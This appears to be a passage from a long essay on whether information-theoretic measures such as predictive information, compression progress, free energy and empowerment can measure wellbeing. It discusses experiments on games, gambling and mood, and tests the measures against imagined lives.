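Most robot controllers approximate predictive information by the mutual information between one sensor reading and the next. *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors* (Martius, Der and Ay, 2013) defines predictive information this way, while acknowledging that real sensor readings rarely depend on the previous reading alone. This one-step version can miss a great deal. For example, someone who repeatedly works two days and then rests for two has 2 bits of predictive information, because the cycle has four equally likely positions. The one-step version gives 0, because a day of either kind is followed equally often by work and by rest.

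Martius and colleagues had another difficulty, which was that a robot that keeps developing new behaviour has no settled statistics to measure. They therefore calculate the measure within a short moving window that starts from the robot's actual state. For a single sensor, and small bell-shaped prediction errors, it comes to

I = ½ log₂ (variance of the readings within the window ÷ variance of the one-step prediction errors)

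If the readings vary 16 times as much as the errors do, the result is 2 bits. The robot can raise this number by moving more widely, as long as it can still predict each next reading. A simulated humanoid that started with no knowledge of its own body developed a large variety of movements, which depended on its physique and surroundings. This is good evidence that the measure encourages exploration, but the experiments did not address whether exploring is good for the agent.

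### Compression progress

The neighbour who has watched the alternating lamp for ten years still has 1 bit of predictive information, and is presumably tired of it. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a measure that takes account of this. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), what counts is how much better an observer gets at describing the past:

progress = bits needed to describe the history before learning − bits needed to describe the same history afterwards

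The lamp changes one evening in ten, and a plain record of 1,000 evenings takes 1,000 bits. Once the neighbour notices that the lamp usually stays as it was, a short code for "no change" reduces the record to about 470 bits. Writing down the rule might take another 30. The neighbour has then made 500 bits of compression progress. This progress happens only once, although the lamp's predictive information remains 0.53 bits. The 30 bits for the rule have to be counted, since otherwise anyone could "compress" a history by moving all of it into the rule.

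There is no general method for finding the shortest program that produces given data, so no observer can be sure of having found the best description. Compression progress therefore depends on the observer and their abilities. For example, a child may make hundreds of bits of progress on a pattern while a mathematician makes none.

Schmidhuber turns this into a design for a curious agent. The agent stores its whole history and keeps trying to compress it further. It receives a reward proportional to the bits it saves, and it learns to choose actions that lead to more such rewards. An agent that sits in the dark soon stops receiving rewards because its history can't be compressed any further, and an agent watching white noise receives none because it can't compress the noise at all. Schmidhuber rejects the traditional notion of surprise as an account of what is novel or interesting, since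 Shannon's theory assigns white noise a great deal of information.

Schmidhuber builds a theory of taste on the same basis. Among comparable things, an observer finds beautiful those they can describe in few bits, and finds a thing interesting for as long as their description of it is getting shorter. Interestingness is thus the rate at which beauty increases. A song that someone has just heard ten times offers no further compression progress, and one with a wholly unfamiliar rhythm and tonality seems arbitrary, so the best song to hear next is somewhere between the two. The clearest case is science. Newton's short law of gravity greatly shortens any record of falling apples, and Einstein's theory shortened it again by accounting for the deviations from Newton's predictions. He extends the explanation to infants at play, composers, dancers and comedians.

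The account of science is persuasive, because finding laws consists largely of replacing long records with short rules. He only postulates the account of art, and argues for it informally. He explicitly excludes pleasures that have nothing to do with compression, such as a hot bath on a cold day or a song that someone loves because it recalls their first kiss. The theory therefore covers only discovery and the pleasure people take in it, which is one part of wellbeing. An objective-list theory of wellbeing could include discovery alongside knowledge.

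Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, redefine interestingness as expected future compression progress, so that an agent can use it before learning from something. With the original measure, an observer finds out how interesting something was after making the effort to learn from it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber think their definition is closer to everyday speech, where people call a thing interesting because they suspect there is more to learn about it.

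Their analysis starts with the agent's compressed history B and adds a new object o. The object may be noise relative to B. It may contain a pattern of its own, which gives some local progress. Or it may make B itself easier to describe, as when learning a grammatical rule helps someone understand sentences heard years before. To measure all three cases on one scale, they consider the shortest program that reproduces B and o together within r steps of computation. Increasing r can shorten this program but never lengthen it. A sudden drop in its length as r increases is a breakthrough, and the object is interesting if further drops are still to come.

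Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that past progress helps predict future progress. The chance of another drop falls exponentially as the time since the last one grows, so a long stretch without a breakthrough is a reason to try other data. The forecast also depends on prior assumptions about which data are likely. For the same history, expected progress is quadratically higher under one standard assumption than under another. They confirm these trends in three very simple systems that can in principle run any computation, including a minimal programming language. They want to help self-improving AI systems choose what to learn from, and don't propose the measure as an account of wellbeing.

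### Free energy

A single observation is enough to calculate free energy, given a model of what might have caused it. Let s be a state of the world that the agent cannot see directly, and o what it observes. The agent's model assigns a probability p(o, s) to the two occurring together, and q(s) is what the agent currently believes about the state. Free energy is

F = Σ q(s) log₂ [q(s) / p(o, s)]

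The formula is easier to understand if we factor p(o, s) in either of two ways. Both resulting expressions contain the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D[q‖p] = Σ q log₂ (q/p), which measures how far the probabilities q are from the probabilities p and is zero only when they are the same.

The probability of o and s together equals the probability of o multiplied by the probability of s given o. Substituting this gives

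F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − log₂ p(o)

The first term is a divergence that measures how far the agent's beliefs are from what it ought to believe after the observation. The second is the surprise, which is large when the model gave the observation a low probability. The divergence is never negative, so free energy is never less than the surprise, and the two are equal when the agent has updated its beliefs correctly. Free energy is useful because working out the correct beliefs directly often takes too much computation, whereas an agent can reduce free energy step by step.

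One can also write the joint probability as the probability of s multiplied by the probability of o given s. Then

F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − Σ q(s) log₂ p(o|s)

The first term, complexity, is how far the agent's beliefs have moved from its earlier ones. The sum that follows is accuracy, or how well the new beliefs account for the observation. Free energy is complexity minus accuracy, so minimizing it means balancing how well the new beliefs explain the observation against how far they move from the earlier ones.

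Suppose a room is warm nine days in ten, and a thermometer that shows only "warm" or "cold" is wrong one time in ten. Today it shows "cold". A false reading on a warm day has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and a true reading on a cold day has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The occupant should therefore think the room equally likely to be warm or cold. The reading had a probability of 0.18 in all, so the surprise is 2.474 bits. The table compares three ways of responding to it:

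| Belief that the room is cold | Divergence | Surprise | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (ignores the reading) | 0.531 | 2.474 | 0 | −3.005 | 3.005 |
| 50% (correct) | 0 | 2.474 | 0.737 | −1.737 | 2.474 |
| 100% (trusts it completely) | 1.000 | 2.474 | 3.322 | −0.152 | 3.474 |

Trusting the thermometer completely explains the reading best but requires the largest change in belief, so the overall result is worse than from ignoring the thermometer.

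No change of belief can bring free energy below 2.474 bits while the thermometer shows "cold", but the occupant can turn on the heater. When the thermometer shows "warm", which the model gives a probability of 0.82, the surprise is only 0.29 bits. According to the free-energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues proposed, living things constantly adjust their beliefs to fit what they sense and act so as to sense what they expect. The account of behaviour built on this principle is called active inference. Chen and Prokopenko point out that its free energy is not the free energy of physics. It shares the name because it can also be written as an energy-like term minus an entropy, but it does not include how much fuel an action uses.

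### Preferences as expectations

The occupant turned on the heater because the room was usually warm. Someone whose room is cold nine days in ten has the opposite model. Their surprise is 0.29 bits for "cold" and 2.474 bits for "warm". If they minimize surprise under that model, they will leave the heater off and open a window on warm days.

Active inference avoids this by treating the states an agent wants as states it expects (Joffily and Coricelli, 2013, *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*). These expectations come partly from evolution. A rabbit that expected to meet foxes would go where the foxes are and leave few descendants, so the surviving rabbits expect to be away from foxes. Similarly, a human body expects to be warm, whatever the weather has been like.

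Current versions keep these built-in expectations apart from ordinary forecasts. Pattisapu, Verbelen and colleagues (2024), in *Free Energy in a Circumplex Model of Emotion*, write them as P(o|C), where C encodes the agent's preferences and a high probability means that the agent wants the observation. To choose between plans, the agent compares their expected free energy:

G = −(expected information gain) − (expected value of log₂ P(o|C))

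*A computational neuroscience perspective on subjective wellbeing within the active inference framework* (Smith, Varshney and colleagues, 2022) describes minimizing G as looking for both information and reward. People who don't know how to reach a goal explore first and pursue it once they know enough.

Suppose the person in the cold house has preferences of 0.99 for "warm" and 0.01 for "cold". Under these preferences, a "cold" reading has a surprisal of 6.64 bits and a "warm" reading has 0.01 bits. The heater always works and the room is always cold without it, so the occupant has nothing to learn about the room under either plan, and the expected free energy is just the average surprisal of the readings. With the heater on, the thermometer shows "warm" nine times in ten, and the expected free energy is 0.68 bits. With it off, the expected free energy is 5.98 bits. The occupant therefore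 turns the heater on, no matter how used to the cold they are.

With this repair, the formula no longer defines what is good for the occupant. One can turn any ordinary scale of preferences into probabilities by taking exponentials and rescaling them to add up to 1, so C can represent a liking for cold rooms, or for counting blades of grass, as easily as a liking for warmth. Unlike empowerment, expected free energy includes what people want, but someone has to supply those preferences, and the number of bits depends on how strongly they are stated. If the occupant's preference for warmth were 0.999, a reading of "cold" would carry a penalty of 9.97 bits instead of 6.64, even though the room had not changed.

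### From free energy to feeling

So far nothing in the theory feels good or bad. Joffily and Coricelli supply the missing step by defining valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a feeling, as the rate at which free energy falls:

valence = −dF/dt

They reason that people approach pleasure and avoid pain, and that if living things also act to reduce free energy, a fall in it should feel good. On this view, feeling depends only on the change, so a person whose free energy is steady feels neither good nor bad, whether it is high or low. In support, they cite the observation that losing a satisfaction produces misery rather than a neutral state, and that the end of misery produces happiness. Magic tricks and jokes also fit, because the pleasure comes when the audience understands what had puzzled them.

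They then read particular emotions off the way the rate itself changes, which is the second derivative. The runs of numbers in this table illustrate each case:

| Emotion | First derivative of F | Second derivative of F | Example, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hope | negative | negative (falling faster and faster) | 5.0, 4.5, 3.5 |
| Happiness | negative | positive (fall slowing down) | 3.5, 3.0, 2.8 |
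| Disappointment | turns from negative to positive | positive | 3.0, 2.8, 3.0 |
| Fear | positive | positive (rising faster and faster) | 2.8, 3.0, 3.6 |
| Unhappiness | positive | negative (rise slowing down) | 3.6, 4.6, 5.0 |
| Relief | turns from positive to negative | negative | 4.6, 5.0, 4.7 |

Philosophers and psychologists usually define these emotions through beliefs and desires. In the paper's example, Lucia is waiting for a train and wants it to be on time. She hopes that it is if she isn't sure, and she is happy if she knows that it is. Joffily and Coricelli define the emotions without mentioning desire or certainty, but they checked whether certainty would follow from their definitions. In 100 runs of a simulation, the agent was on average less certain after the onset of hope or fear than after the onset of happiness or unhappiness, as the traditional view would predict. The gap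 was wide when the simulated world changed often and narrow when it did not.

Joffily and Coricelli simulated a player at a slot machine. The machine paid out half the time for 100 plays, then switched every 20 plays between paying out nine times in ten and one time in ten, and finally repeated its first 100 results. A simple learner that assumed fixed odds settled on an estimate of one half and missed every switch. Joffily and Coricelli then let valence affect learning. When free energy was rising, the learner became less sure of its estimate and gave more weight to recent results, and when free energy was falling, it did the reverse. With this change and a slightly negative "mood" that kept it a little unsure throughout, the learner followed the switches. It did about as well as a more complex program that explicitly estimated how changeable the machine was.

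The result shows that a signal of this kind is useful, so evolution could have favored one. It is weaker evidence that the signal is what people feel, since a program can adjust its learning rate without feeling anything.

Other researchers keep the general idea but choose a different quantity. *Mastering uncertainty*, a paper on why people enjoy difficult video games, compares how fast prediction error falls with how fast the player expected it to fall. Improving at the expected rate is then neutral, and only improving faster feels good. Hesp and colleagues tie valence to the agent's confidence in its own model of action. Pattisapu and colleagues report that in this work, a simulated animal in a T-shaped maze took more risks as its confidence rose and became more cautious after the experimenters moved the reward. Hesp and colleagues call this signal affective charge, and *Born to act* describes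 it as the agent's confidence about the future its plans will bring.

Pattisapu and colleagues themselves define valence as the utility of an observation minus the utility that the agent expected, where utility is log₂ P(o|C). This is easy to calculate for the occupant with the thermometer:

| Heater | Expected utility | Valence if it shows "warm" | Valence if it shows "cold" |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | −0.68 | +0.66 | −5.97 |
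| Off | −5.98 | +5.97 | −0.66 |

A reading of "warm" delights an agent in a cold house, where it is unexpected, but barely affects one in a heated house, which seems true to life. A second dimension, arousal, distinguishes emotions of equal valence. It is defined as the agent's uncertainty about the state of the world. In simulations, agents looked for a lost object. One that wrongly remembered where the object was started out calm, became "angry" when it was not there, and relaxed on finding it. When there was no object to find, an agent that allowed for this possibility calmed down, while one that was certain the object must be somewhere swung between anger and depression. The sequence is plausible, but the emotion words come from a standard diagram that names each combination of valence and arousal.

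Balduzzi (2026), in *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale*, lists questions that accounts based on a rate of change leave open. These accounts don't explain where the reference point comes from, unless the modeller chooses a goal. They don't explain why some losses are painful and others go unfelt, as when a stroke destroys a large region of the brain without causing pain. They also don't explain why the pain of a cut is in the finger while hunger is diffuse, or when a feeling misrepresents the state of the body, as it does when an amputee's missing limb hurts. Balduzzi proposes instead that a feeling is good or bad according to whether the body's internal signals register movement away from death or towards it. Nobody has to choose this reference point, but the support so far comes from known clinical cases and a small simulated body.

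### From feeling to wellbeing

Under Joffily and Coricelli's definition, total valence over a period is the sum of all the falls in free energy minus all the rises, which equals the free energy at the start minus the free energy at the end. In the table of emotions, free energy goes from 5.0 bits to 4.7, so total valence is 0.3 bits, and any other route between those two values would give the same total. Even if the definition is correct, this is a strange result for a hedonist who hopes to measure a life by adding up valence, as Bentham added up pleasures, because a month of agony followed by a full recovery would have the same total as a month in which nothing happened.

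Pattisapu and colleagues' version has a similar problem. If an agent's forecasts are accurate, its good and bad surprises cancel out on average. With the heater on, the occupant's valence is +0.66 nine times in ten and −5.97 one time in ten, which averages to zero. With the heater off, average valence is also zero, even though the warm and cold houses differ by 5.3 bits in expected utility. These formulas may describe how moods rise and fall, but their total isn't enough to measure how well someone's life is going.

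Joffily and Coricelli also calculate valence separately at each level of the agent's model, from raw sensation up to abstract matters such as social rank. That allows for mixed feelings, such as those of an exhausted runner who is winning. A person therefore has many valences at once, and the definition includes no rule for combining them.

In *The Predictive Dynamics of Happiness and Well-Being*, Miller, Rietveld and Kiverstein (2021) relate feeling to wellbeing differently. They accept that valence reflects the change in prediction error over time, which they call error dynamics, and use it to explain momentary happiness. In their account, lasting wellbeing depends on how well a person's predictive model regulates what they do. Feelings are part of that regulation, and someone in good mental health lets them guide action, which helps them avoid the rigid patterns of thought and behaviour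 found in mental illness. This account bases wellbeing on how a person functions and doesn't add anything up, so it avoids the problem with totals.

Related papers cover timescales between a momentary feeling and a whole life. *How mood tunes prediction* suggests that when people say how their day is going, they are reporting how they expect their free energy to change. *Playfulness and the meaningful life* extends this to the errors a person expects in the more distant future. It describes someone who repeatedly fails to get what they want or need and comes to expect failure. Such a person may stay in a dull job or an unhealthy relationship because nothing they do seems likely to make a difference.

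The example shows how much the theory depends on preferences. If only low surprise mattered, a person who expected to fail and did fail would be doing well. Under the theory, the failure is an error because the person still wants something better. If they stopped wanting it, that error would disappear, and the theory would imply that they were fine unless it included another reason to consider their situation bad.

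Smith and colleagues make the most direct link to what psychologists measure by proposing that people who succeed in minimizing free energy, both about present observations and about plans, will report high subjective wellbeing. People could do this in different ways because they differ in what they prefer, how far ahead they plan and how stable they believe the world is. Earlier work had suggested that chronic failure to reduce free energy leads to negative emotion, but when Smith and colleagues wrote, nobody had tested whether success goes with high wellbeing.

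## Testing the measures against what people value

Experiments can show whether people act as though they want to increase a measure, and whether they feel better when it rises. Most evidence of both kinds comes from games and small gambles. This evidence can't settle whether increasing a measure is good for people, because people often seek things that harm them. It therefore also helps to compare the measures with considered judgements about particular lives.

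### What players seek

In Little Alchemy 2, an online game without a score, players start with earth, fire, water and air and combine elements two at a time to make new ones. Earth and fire make lava, but most of the 259,560 possible combinations make nothing. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed the choices of 29,493 players. It defined an element's empowerment as the number of new elements it can help to make. "Human" has an empowerment of 83, while "alien" has an empowerment of 1 because it can only help to make a UFO.

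This count can be converted to bits. Across all possible partners, "human" can produce any of 83 new elements or nothing, which makes 84 outcomes, or 6.39 bits. "Alien" has two outcomes, or 1 bit.

Players don't know in advance what a combination will make, so the researchers trained neural networks to predict it from the meanings of the words. They then compared each combination a player tried with a random one the same player could have tried. Players favoured combinations with higher expected empowerment (a regression coefficient of 0.38) and, to a lesser extent, elements they had seldom used (0.22). They were also more likely to keep playing after making an empowering element. Recent success in itself made them more likely to stop, perhaps because they liked to finish after a success.

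Much of the preference for empowerment, however, seems to be a preference for combinations that work at all. A combination that makes nothing has no empowerment, so anyone who avoids failures will appear to seek empowerment. When Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with other successful ones, and failures only with failures, the coefficient fell from 0.38 to 0.08. In this kind of regression, that means each unit of difference in empowerment multiplies the odds of a choice by 1.08 instead of 1.46. The comparison is rough because the two analyses scored empowerment in slightly different ways. The remaining preference is weak, but clearly detectable because the sample is so large.

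Brändle and colleagues also paid people to play one of two simplified versions of the game. The rules were the same in both, but 97 participants saw ordinary names and pictures, while 98 saw nonsense names such as "Vode" and "Flut" and scrambled pictures. The coefficient was 0.30 with ordinary names and −0.05 with nonsense names. Each element led to just as many others in both versions, so people evidently pursue the influence they can foresee. An outsider who calculates a person's empowerment from the true rules of their situation may therefore get a number that has little to do with what the person is pursuing.

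*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) used a richer game and the standard formula. In the study, 26 children and 24 adults played Crafter, a game like Minecraft in which players gather materials, build tools and try to stay alive. They could play for up to 20 minutes and were given no goal. Players who unlocked more of the game's achievements had higher empowerment and had been in a greater variety of states (p < 0.05 for both). The novelty of their experiences, which the researchers call information gain, showed no such relation.

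Empowerment correlates with achievements partly because both reflect how many effects a player has discovered. To calculate empowerment, Lidayan and colleagues ran the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm on the actions each player had tried, treated untried actions as having unpredictable results, and added up the scores for all situations. The total therefore tends to grow as a player tries more things. Achievements mark every meaningful change that a player can bring about.

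Players may also accumulate influence without wanting it. The researchers trained a program whose only rewards were for unlocking achievements and staying healthy, and it ended up with more empowerment than the children. A player who wants a pickaxe, and then the things a pickaxe makes possible, will look much like one who seeks influence. The children's remarks to themselves fit this explanation, though only ten children talked enough to analyse, which is too few to confirm it. Among those ten, children who stated a goal more often ("I need meat!") unlocked more achievements per game (ρ = 0.8), but children who asked more questions did not.

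These results modestly support the idea that people seek something like empowerment, which is part of the larger claim in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that human values derive from it. They provide little evidence about whether people benefit from seeking it. For example, sixteen of the Little Alchemy players each tried more than 10,000 combinations, but the data don't show whether that was a good use of their time.

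### What players enjoy

Melnikoff, Carlson and Stillman (2022) come closer to wellbeing in *A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow*, because they asked people how they felt. Flow is the state of being immersed in what one is doing. They propose that it increases with the mutual information between means and ends, I(M;E), where M is what a person brings about in pursuit of a goal and E is whether they achieve it.

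In their main task, a tile appears on a screen and the player tries to press a key before it disappears. A hit makes a ten-cent jackpot more likely. If the player hits half the tiles, and the chance of a jackpot is 90% after a hit and 10% after a miss, then I(M;E) is 0.53 bits, as it was for Ann's wall. The researchers secretly controlled the hit rate by varying how long the tile stayed on the screen. In two experiments with 365 and 249 participants, flow rose with I(M;E), which was unrelated to a game's average payout. In the second experiment, participants also tended to choose the game with the higher I(M;E) when asked which they would rather play again, but they did not rate it as significantly more enjoyable.

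A third experiment, with 244 participants, was a harder test of the theory. In all three games, a hit won a jackpot. A miss won nothing in one game, cost two cents in another, and had an equal chance of either result in the third, mixed game. The mixed game has three possible outcomes and 1.5 bits, while the others have 1 bit each. Flow was highest in the mixed game, as predicted, even though the game with no penalties paid better. Players enjoyed the mixed game more than the one that always punished misses, but not significantly more than the one that never did.

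The last experiment shows that this measure is very different from a measure of control. A group of 397 people played Rock, Paper, Scissors (1.58 bits) and Odds vs. Evens (1 bit) against a computer that chose at random. Rock, Paper, Scissors produced more flow and more enjoyment (0.59 on both scales), although it paid an average of two thirds of a cent per round, compared with one cent for the other game. Because the computer chose at random, a player's choice of hand had no effect on the chance of winning, so players' influence over their winnings was 0 bits in both games. Their immersion tracked how much the opponent's hand revealed about the result.

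However, another experiment, with 941 people, found that mutual information predicted flow among those who played the tile game but not among those who watched it. This link apparently holds only when people feel that they are the ones taking part.

The number of bits also depends on how a player thinks of the task, so two people playing the same game may have different numbers. Melnikoff and colleagues note that one darts player may care only about hitting the bullseye while another cares how close each dart lands. *Optimal Task Representations for Engagement, Enjoyment, and Performance* supports this with three further experiments on how people represent what they are doing.

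This is an impressive theory of flow, since it made surprising predictions that turned out to be right. But it has an obvious problem as a theory of wellbeing, because slot machines score very high. The symbols on the reels remove all doubt about a highly uncertain payout, so a system that maximized I(M;E) for its users could raise the measure by building casinos. Melnikoff and colleagues rightly cite slot machines as evidence for their theory of flow, since the machines do absorb people.

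Game designers have long known that complete control is dull. According to *Mastering uncertainty*, many aim for a 50% chance of winning, where the result is most uncertain. If people simply enjoyed having reliable effects on the world, they might be content to pop bubble wrap forever. But people also play idle games, which offer no apparent challenge, and very hard "Soulslike" games, in which they fail over and over. The level of certainty or control that people enjoy therefore seems to vary.

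### Happiness and expectations

The best-tested formula for momentary happiness comes from gambling experiments. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had 26 people choose 150 times between a certain sum and a gamble, and asked them every two or three choices how happy they were. Their model is

happiness = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

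Here t is the current trial and the sums run over all trials j so far. CR is a certain (guaranteed) reward the person chose, EV is the expected value of a gamble they chose, and RPE is the reward prediction error, the amount they won minus the amount they expected. The weights w differ from person to person. The forgetting factor γ averaged 0.61, so a win from five trials ago has about 8% (0.61⁵) of its original effect.

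The model explained 47% of the variation in a typical person's ratings. Total winnings mattered little. Participants' money grew from £20 to an average of £28.51, but their happiness went from 60 to 54 on a 100-point scale, a difference that could be chance. The same pattern appeared among 18,420 people who played a shorter version on their phones. FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in a register of replications, records that a preregistered repeat in 2021 mostly confirmed the results. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, reproduced the main findings in four more groups, where a version of the model explained 47% to 69% of the variation.

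Prediction errors in this model can be positive or negative, but surprise in bits is never negative. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020), 75 participants bet on races between two cars, each worth a random number of points. Their happiness depended on whether the chosen car won and how unexpected the result was, and the model did better when it ignored the number of points. Someone who bets on a car with a 20% chance of winning is happy if it wins, and someone who bets on a car with an 80% chance is unhappy if it loses. Both results had a 20% chance, so the surprise is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits in each case, and a formula that contains only surprise would give both people the same wellbeing.

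People do sometimes like low surprise for its own sake. Trapp, Guitart-Masip and Schröger (2022), in *A link between age, affect, and predictions?*, describe experiments in which participants preferred images that had regularly appeared together over equally familiar images that had appeared at random. They suggest that correct predictions are slightly rewarding in themselves in perception, whereas in gambling the prize determines which errors are welcome. Unstable surroundings may also make people less happy. In the car races, average happiness was 55.0 when one car stayed the favourite and 49.5 when the favourite kept changing, though participants also made worse choices in the changing races, which may explain some of the gap.

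All of this concerns feelings over a few minutes. In *Complex affect dynamic measures add limited information*, Dejonckheere, Mestdagh and colleagues tested whether the way moods change over days also indicates how well a person is doing. They combined 15 studies in which 1,777 people repeatedly recorded their feelings in daily life, and calculated 16 measures, from simple averages to the density of the network of influences between emotions. Average positive and average negative mood each explained at least 11% of the differences in life satisfaction. Once the researchers accounted for these averages, no other measure explained more than an additional 3%, and once they also accounted for the variability of moods, no remaining measure explained more than an additional 2%. The results for depressive symptoms were similar. For symptoms of borderline personality disorder, variability in negative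 mood was the best single predictor, explaining 24% of the differences between people.

One of the 16 measures, emotional inertia, is closely related to predictive information. It is how strongly a person's mood at one moment predicts their mood at the next. If moods follow a bell curve and the correlation between consecutive ratings is r, their one-step predictive information is −½ log₂(1 − r²), so a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.21 bits. Even before adjustment, inertia explained at most 3% of the differences in any outcome. Anyone who proposes a subtle measure of how feelings change over time should first check that it explains outcomes better than the average of people's mood ratings.

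### When more options don't help

Adding an option cannot lower potential empowerment, since the calculation can give the new option zero probability. Going from 6 distinguishable products to 24 raises it by 2 bits. Some psychologists believe that extra options can nevertheless leave people less satisfied with what they choose, or less willing to choose at all. They call this choice overload.

*Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants and found that having more options had a mean effect of virtually zero, with large differences between experiments. *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) examined 99 results from 7,202 participants and found that more options do harm when they are complicated to compare, when the decision is difficult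 (for example, because time is short), when people don't know what they want, and when they want to decide with little effort. The overall effect was significant once these conditions were taken into account.

The two reviews are compatible, and both make it harder to equate bits with welfare. The average effect of having more options is not clearly positive, whereas it would be if more options reliably made people better off. The benefit seems to depend on the person and the decision. Anticipated regret may be part of the reason. It can lead people to postpone or abandon a choice, according to a UCLA Anderson Review report on a 2024 study of online shopping.

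A defender of empowerment can reply that deciding takes time and attention, and that a proper calculation would include them. Someone who spends an hour comparing 24 jams has lost an hour they could have used for other things. This reply is fair, and it might turn some cases of overload into losses of empowerment, but it requires a model of how the person thinks, which the standard formula leaves out. These are also studies of shoppers, so they are weak evidence about whether people benefit from having more careers to choose from, or more places where they may live.

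### Three lives

The experiments cover minutes and small stakes, so philosophers' usual method of testing a theory against imagined lives is still useful. The first imagined person is a beekeeper on a small island who loves her work and her few friends and does not want to go anywhere else. The second is a chief executive with enormous influence and constant nerve pain that never stops her from doing anything. The third is a farm labourer who has always been poor, has stopped hoping for anything better, and says he is content.

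| | Beekeeper | Executive | Labourer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Good life | Bad life | Good, if his contentment is real |
| Desire theory | Good life | Her strongest desire may be unmet | Good, unless full information would change what he wants |
| Objective list | Good in friendship, perhaps narrow | Achievement, but with great suffering | Bad, if he lacks the goods on the list |
| Capability approach | Depends on whether she could leave | Rich in most ways, but she can't be free of pain | Bad |
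| Potential empowerment | Low over an hour, and over a year if she can't leave | Very high | Low |

The beekeeper's potential empowerment depends on the ferry. If one runs every week, she could be almost anywhere within a month, and over that horizon her potential empowerment may be close to that of someone in a city. If the ferry stops for good, her potential empowerment falls sharply, even though she was never going to leave and her days stay the same. Hedonists would count this as a loss only if she minds, while a capability theorist would count it as one regardless, because staying is no longer her choice. Her effective empowerment doesn't change, since she does the same rounds either way.

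The executive's case is a much bigger problem for empowerment. By assumption, her pain doesn't make it harder for her to think or act, as pain usually does. If a doctor permanently cures the executive's pain, her empowerment changes by 0 bits, because her actions had no effect on the pain before and have none afterward. If the doctor instead gives her a button that switches the pain on and off, she gains 1 bit, as much as she would from a new lamp with a working switch. No plausible theory of wellbeing would give the cure no value and the button only as much value as the lamp.

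Most of the other measures also fail to reflect how bad constant pain is for a person. Pain that never varies is perfectly predictable, so it has no predictive information and allows no further compression progress. It causes little surprise once she expects it, and under Joffily and Coricelli's definition of valence, steady free energy is neither good nor bad. Only versions of free energy with built-in preferences can give her a lower score because of the pain.

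For the labourer, the comparison goes the other way. Measures that depend on what he expects or wants will tend to overrate his life. In Rutledge and colleagues' model, a gamble that pays R adds

w₂EV + w₃(R − EV) = w₃R − (w₃ − w₂)EV

to his happiness when he learns the result. The weight w₃ on prediction errors was on average larger than the weight w₂ on expectations, so the less he expected, the happier a given result makes him. Low expectations do have a cost, because looking forward to something also raises happiness. If his forecasts are accurate, the errors average zero and what remains is w₂EV, which is higher for people with better prospects. The model therefore doesn't imply that he is as happy as anyone else, only that he will be easier to please.

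Real people who have given up may not even benefit from pleasant surprises. Wang and colleagues found that people with more symptoms specific to depression reacted less to both positive and negative prediction errors. The correlations were modest, and most participants were not patients.

Potential empowerment measures what the labourer could do, however resigned he is. It is low because he has no money, little schooling and few places to go, and it would stay low if he became more cheerful. This is the strongest case for the measure. Sen used examples of people in similar positions to argue that satisfaction is a poor guide to how someone is faring. But the measure loses this advantage if an assistant estimates his options from what he believes is possible or from what he usually does.

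### Can bits measure capabilities?

A defender of empowerment may reply that the score is meant to measure what a person is able to do and be, not their mood. This is what Sen and Nussbaum care about, and how people use their opportunities is up to them. On this view, the beekeeper's low score after the ferry stops is correct, and so is the labourer's.

The number of bits doesn't depend on what is at stake, just as it didn't for Ann's coin. Suppose one woman can become a nurse or a teacher, while another is ruled by a tyrant who lets her choose only which hand to lose. Each can reliably bring about either of two outcomes, so each has 1 bit. A capability theorist would first ask what the outcomes are worth. Being able to be healthy is on Nussbaum's list because health matters, not because of how many ways there are to be healthy.

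Adding up choices from different areas of life makes this worse, because the bits from independent choices add. Suppose a government takes away a woman's vote in a contest between two candidates and increases the number of television channels she can watch from 16 to 64. She loses at most 1 bit if we count her choice of which box to tick, and almost none if we count her influence on who wins. The extra channels give her 2 bits, so by this measure she is better off.

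Bits and capabilities usually agree when one person can do everything another can and more. The first person has at least as much empowerment, and most capability theorists would say they are at least as free, though Sen's malaria example is an exception. We can make that comparison without calculating anything. Numbers would be useful in the harder cases, where each person can do things the other can't, but the answer there depends on how much those things are worth.

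## Deciding which systems the measures apply to

The beekeeper, the executive and the labourer are people, so they clearly have wellbeing to measure, but the formulas apply equally well to the island's ferry. Empowerment requires only variables labelled as actions and observations, and free energy requires only a boundary between an inside and an outside. Whoever does the calculation chooses the labels and the boundary, and can get a result whether or not the system can be well or badly off.

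Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, study how much useful energy an agent can extract from its surroundings. They define both the agent and the environment as channels with finite memory that turn one sequence of symbols into another. The key difference is that the agent acts first. If we swap the labels, we can calculate how much the environment influences what the agent does and call the result the environment's empowerment.

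One can calculate empowerment even for an output that no agent controls. Suppose a branch taps a light switch whenever the wind blows. The probabilities that connect the switch to the lamp are the same as if a person were pressing the switch, so the score is the same. The score measures how much influence somebody would have if they controlled the switch.

### A magnet, a thermostat and a bank of switches

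Chen and Prokopenko calculate the measures for the Ising model by treating each site on the grid as an agent. A site's action is to flip its spin or leave it alone. Its sensor reading is its energy, which depends on how many of its four neighbours point the same way as it does. If three neighbours point up and one points down, flipping reverses the sign of the energy, so the two actions give different readings and the site has 1 bit of empowerment. If two point up and two point down, the energy is zero whatever the site does, so it has 0 bits.

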